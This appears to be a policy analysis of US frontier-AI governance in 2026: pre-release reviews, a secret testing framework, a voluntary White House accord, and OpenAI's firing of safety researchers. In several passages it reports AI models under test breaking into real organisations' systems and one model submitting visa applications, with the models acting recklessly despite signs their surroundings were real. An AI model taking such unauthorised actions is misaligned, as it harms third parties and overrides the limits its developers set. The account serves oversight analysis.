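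OpenAI's own safety framework did not forbid a wider release. The company had found that Sol did not reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. But OpenAI also wrote that tests can't capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as a reason for a phased release. It might have chosen a gradual launch anyway, though probably not one in which officials vetted the customers.

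The testing centre then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would go on general release two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company a green light. A White House official objected to the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

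The official was right about the law, since no statute or order required OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI's statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that the decision was entirely the company's, because it objected to the arrangement in the same paragraph where it announced that it was complying.

### The break-ins of the summer

Between 30 July and 9 September, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. That September, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Meta and Google also confirmed that some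 of their models had entered companies' systems during tests.

The June order mainly addressed what attackers or defenders could do with a powerful model. The summer's incidents showed that a model could also attack someone while its developer was still testing it. Pre-release review is badly suited to preventing such attacks, because they may happen before the developer has anything to submit.

### The August framework

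Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline and presented it at the White House three days later to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The White House did not publish the text.

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who were briefed on it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) from 4 August says it would cover closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it, and even its own employees would have limited access. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge.

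Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions. This makes the tests more relevant to what customers will get, but it also means a developer could run a dangerous model internally for months before the government sees it.

The framework exempts open-weight models and does not restrict them after release. This is backwards for safety, because nobody can recall an open model the way Anthropic recalled Fable 5. The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy, because American limits would burden American companies without stopping their Chinese competitors from releasing open models. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering extending the framework to open models.

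The Hugging Face break-in exposed another gap in the framework, which has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that a model causes before its release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. The companies involved were also working largely from memory, because the White House had not let them scan or photograph the final document. They were still unsure which models counted, and one source summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". They were also unsure whom to approach and who would review their models.

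It is unclear which releases have gone through the framework. GPT-5.6 came out too early to have done so. Protect Democracy wrote on 1 September that new models were moving through the review, but its court filing cites no examples. OpenAI's Astra, released around that time, would be an obvious candidate because it was the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for hacking risk.

### What needs to be secret

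Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and sued on 1 September. The first 132 pages it received were almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them except the names of two officials who took part in the discussions.

On 30 October the government withheld the remaining 30 records in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that officials had to provide. The index lists a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", which the government withheld under three exemptions, including one for classified information. Yet the June order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking, and Constantin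 reported in August that the framework itself was not classified. Officials may have classified some of it later, or the August description may have been incomplete.

The government has good reason to keep the benchmark secret. If it published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn which abilities worry the NSA most. The case for keeping the threshold secret is less clear, though a developer that knew exactly where it was could aim just below it.

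Neither argument applies to the review procedure. An attacker gains nothing from knowing which office a company calls, how long the review lasts, what happens after a bad result or how a company can challenge that result. Publishing these rules would also help the companies, which couldn't remember them reliably.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Early access to a frontier model is commercially valuable, and officials help choose who gets it. Judge Lin had already found that the same administration retaliated against Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's models get the same treatment as OpenAI's.

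Josh Becker, a California state senator, supported Protect Democracy's lawsuit with a declaration. According to the filing, state legislators were voting on AI standards without seeing the federal ones. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also asked the White House to publish the framework, in a letter that Semafor obtained. They wanted the review's parameters, which the government could release without revealing the tests. Congressional committees that already handle classified material could examine the rest.

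### Could a company refuse?

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| How | Export-control directive | Request from two White House offices |
| Who had access in the meantime | Nobody | About 20 partners |
| Wait for general access | 19 days | 13 days |

Whether a company gains by agreeing to a delay depends on what it expects to happen if it refuses. If a day of delay and a day of suspension cost the same, accepting a 13-day delay to avoid a 19-day suspension is worthwhile only if the company thinks the chance of suspension after a refusal is at least 68%. But a suspension costs more per day because it cuts off customers who already rely on the model, and Anthropic could not know in June that it would last only 19 days. If each day of suspension cost five times as much as a day of delay, a 14% chance would be enough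 to justify the delay. A company can make this calculation even if the official asking for the delay never mentions the export office.

The Information described staged releases as the "new normal" after the government's confrontation with Anthropic, but there is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before the launch, and it lost its models under a directive that followed a suspected jailbreak, not a refusal to cooperate. No frontier developer is publicly known to have refused a review, so the consequences of refusing are unknown.

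The scheme is therefore voluntary in law, but a company would be taking a serious risk if it treated the scheme as optional. Only rules that limit the government as well as the developer could protect companies from this kind of pressure. Anthropic asked for such rules in its statement on the directive, while accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

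The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let a company challenge a suspension at a hearing and then in court. OpenAI had neither option over GPT-5.6 because the government had only made a request, so there was no decision for a judge to review.

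## The White House accord of September 2026

The testing framework the White House finished in August covered models close to release, but that summer's break-ins happened while companies were still testing. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed a one-page accord on how developers should control their models from training onwards. It has no legal force. The same day, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board and civil penalties.

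Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both joined the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign. Trump called the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* uses its other name, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

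### Four layers of control

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, goes through the four layers of control that a company should have:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after deployment. This covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The company also makes sure that its models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
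2. **An internal team.** Its members check that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **An independent committee of the board.** These directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and make sure that the company deals with the problems.

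Banks have long used a similar structure so that the people who run a control are not the only ones judging it. The accord would have been useful in the incidents Anthropic disclosed, in which a configuration mistake connected test models to the internet. The internal team would have had to look for such mistakes before the tests began. The external auditor would have checked how well the team found them, and the directors would have heard about any that remained unfixed.

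The internal team would also fill a gap, since most of the safety frameworks that SaferAI graded had scored zero on internal audit. But the team can only help if managers listen to it. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

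The accord addresses that problem with the board committee, which auditors can approach without going through the executives. This will work better at some companies than at others. OpenAI's deal with the attorneys general of California and Delaware already requires its directors to put the company's mission first in safety decisions. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so a director who delayed a model against his wishes might soon be removed.

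### What the accord leaves out

The accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it and still has no penalties. It doesn't require anyone to publish the auditor's findings, which go to the company's own board. No public body is responsible for checking whether a company has set up the four layers or whether they work. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

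The accord also doesn't oblige a company to hold back a dangerous model. An auditor could find that a company's monitoring works perfectly and has detected a serious risk, and the company could still release the model without breaking its commitments. The Seoul commitments of 2024 were stronger on this point, at least on paper.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Besides choosing their own auditors, they will therefore have a large part in writing the standards those auditors apply.

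Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this kind of gap a giant loophole and asked who audits the auditors. Her company sells AI assessments and would gain from a rule limiting this work to accredited firms, but her question is a good one because, under the accord, a company could hire an inexperienced firm that badly wants to keep it as a client. Illinois's law at least limits which firms a company can choose.

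### The bill that Cruz blocked

Democratic Senators Mark Warner and Brian Schatz wanted to make several of these measures compulsory. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would have created an AI Safety Board, set civil penalties, and required companies to report incidents and give access to new models 45 days before release. By comparison, Trump's June order gave the government up to 30 days with a model, and only if the developer agreed.

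Warner asked the Senate on 29 September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026). Warner promised to keep trying but expected Congress to be away until after the November election.

Cruz had strong reasons to object to Warner's request. He chairs the Commerce Committee, where he had been negotiating his own bill, and the request would have settled the matter without the committee. Cruz's side also wanted federal law to override state AI laws, and Democrats would have had less reason to accept that if they had already passed new federal duties in a separate bill.

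### Did the accord displace the bill?

Warner's bill had very little chance of passing that day with or without the accord, though the matching dates look suspicious, since a company that wants to prevent a law would make its promise just when the law comes up. If each of the 100 senators had independently had only a 3% chance of objecting to the bill, the chance that nobody would object was about 5%.

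The more ambitious Senate talks had also stalled before the signing, as Everett and Gold reported that morning. The senators' disputes over government power and testing are enough to explain the delay, though some senators may already have lost interest because they knew the White House was planning something with the companies.

Cruz's conduct the next day also suggests that the accord was not decisive. He blocked a bill by a fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn, that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The accord does not address deepfakes, so it can't explain his objection.

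So the accord probably coincided with the bill's failure without causing it. It may still make a later law less likely, and the administration's statements are better evidence of this than the timing. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance promoted working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump said that the companies should police themselves. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said on X that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

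The companies had given more mixed signals. Two weeks before the signing, OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act in the House (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". Neither statement proves much about what the company behind it would do if a law were close to passing.

In the economic models of forestalling, companies offer a promise and legislators decide whether it is good enough. In this case the president seems to have wanted the promise at least as much as the companies did. The election was five weeks away, and opposition to data centres was hurting Republicans. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. The accord let Trump respond to these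 worries without legislation.

Trump also had political ties to some signatories. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The donations don't show that the couple bought a weak accord, since Trump had opposed new AI rules for other reasons, but they are one more reason to want an enforcer who doesn't depend on the president.

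House members from both parties were again proposing safety bills in November, so if the accord was meant to calm Congress, it didn't work for long.

### The case for signing anyway

The accord's main strength is its speed. The companies signed it 20 days after Anthropic disclosed the last of its four break-ins, while Illinois's mandatory audits are more than a year away. A developer that hires a competent auditor this winter may find a fault that no state official would have looked for until 2028.

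The accord could also make it easier for a careful company to spend money on safety, because its main rivals have promised to do the same. This matters most for the external audit, since a company may hesitate to let in outside auditors if its competitors don't. But nobody can punish a company that signs the accord and then does nothing to carry it out.

The accord also appealed to supporters of light regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thought it left some questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

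Finally, the text could become law. The companies acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and committed to them regardless. Similarly, in 2023, Biden's executive order turned some of the companies' promises into a duty to report. Legislators could adopt the four layers as they stand and add a deadline, a published summary and a fine.

State law may also have strengthened the voluntary accord. Illinois made external audits compulsory for large frontier developers in July 2026, so when the companies promised to hire auditors, they were partly promising to do early what the state would soon require of many of them. The companies also had their own ideas about outside checks. Rubio-Licht relays a CNN report that the talks between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about a standards body grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google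 DeepMind.

### What had happened by December

Trump said at the signing that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he named no members. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. The force may have grown out of Trump's idea for a board, but he did not present it as that board, and no separate board seems to exist.

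The force is a group of officials, not an independent safety board. One vice chair, Emil Michael, wrote the Pentagon's memo declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Another, Scott Kupor, is a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders are among the largest donors to the campaign for light AI regulation. Anthropic, which is on the force's list, could reasonably fear unfair treatment, and the public could reasonably fear that the force will be lenient towards the other companies.

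Andrew Ferguson, the third vice chair, may matter most because he chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. If a developer announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, the commission could have a case. It would have a much harder time acting against a company that hired a lenient auditor and described the audit truthfully.

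The force's first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. By mid-October the force had adopted a charter and told the companies to report incidents, which the accord had not required. "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," it warned, as quoted in Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The force had no new law behind it, but after the June export-control directive, companies could not be sure that ignoring the warning was safe.

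On 3 December the force and the six companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026) lists these dates from a White House statement in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Part of the accord | What each company agreed to do | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap by 31 December and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards must be |
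| Internal team | Form it by 31 December | What happens if managers ignore it |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December | When the audit must end and who may read it |
| Board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | Whether it can stop a release |

More than two months after the signing, the main result was a timetable for setting up the four layers. The dates are still an improvement, because journalists can ask each company in January for the name of its auditor. But they remain voluntary, and their order is odd, because a company is due to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have minimum standards for the auditor to check. The auditor could spend that month helping to write the standards, but it would then be assessing its own advice.

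### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October, ten days after Brockman signed the accord, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute over the firings partly concerns METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, so it is an early test of what happens when a company's staff work closely with the outsiders examining it.

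OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had committed a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not say what information was involved (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that advanced models can still be monitored. According to a letter the three sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he carefully removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate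 interests.

Both sides could be partly right. An investigation of a break-in involves stolen credentials and other details that a company has good reason to protect, and permission to talk to an evaluator doesn't cover sending it everything. Korbak could have broken a rule while trying to do his job well. OpenAI is also unlikely to have been determined to hide the incident, since it invited METR in and METR published a detailed report in late August.

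But outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the researchers shared, and OpenAI's own staff may not be able to either. The researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement over safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because an employee who doesn't know exactly where Korbak went wrong has good reason to tell the next evaluator as little as possible.

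An evaluator can run its own tests on a model, but it needs employees to tell it which tests the company left out, which warnings managers rejected and which records to ask for. A company could make it much safer for employees to speak by signing an agreement with the evaluator before the work starts that sets out what staff may share and whom they should ask when they are unsure. Someone other than the managers under examination, such as the board committee in the accord, could review any dismissal of an employee who had dealt with the evaluator.

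Existing law doesn't clearly fill the gap. The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover reports to officials and superiors, but not to a private evaluator like METR. Legislators could extend the protections to reports made to evaluators.

The accord contains no such protection. OpenAI has promised to hire an auditor by 31 December. The auditor will have to question people who know that three of their colleagues lost their jobs, and that one of the three blames his conversations with the previous outside investigator.
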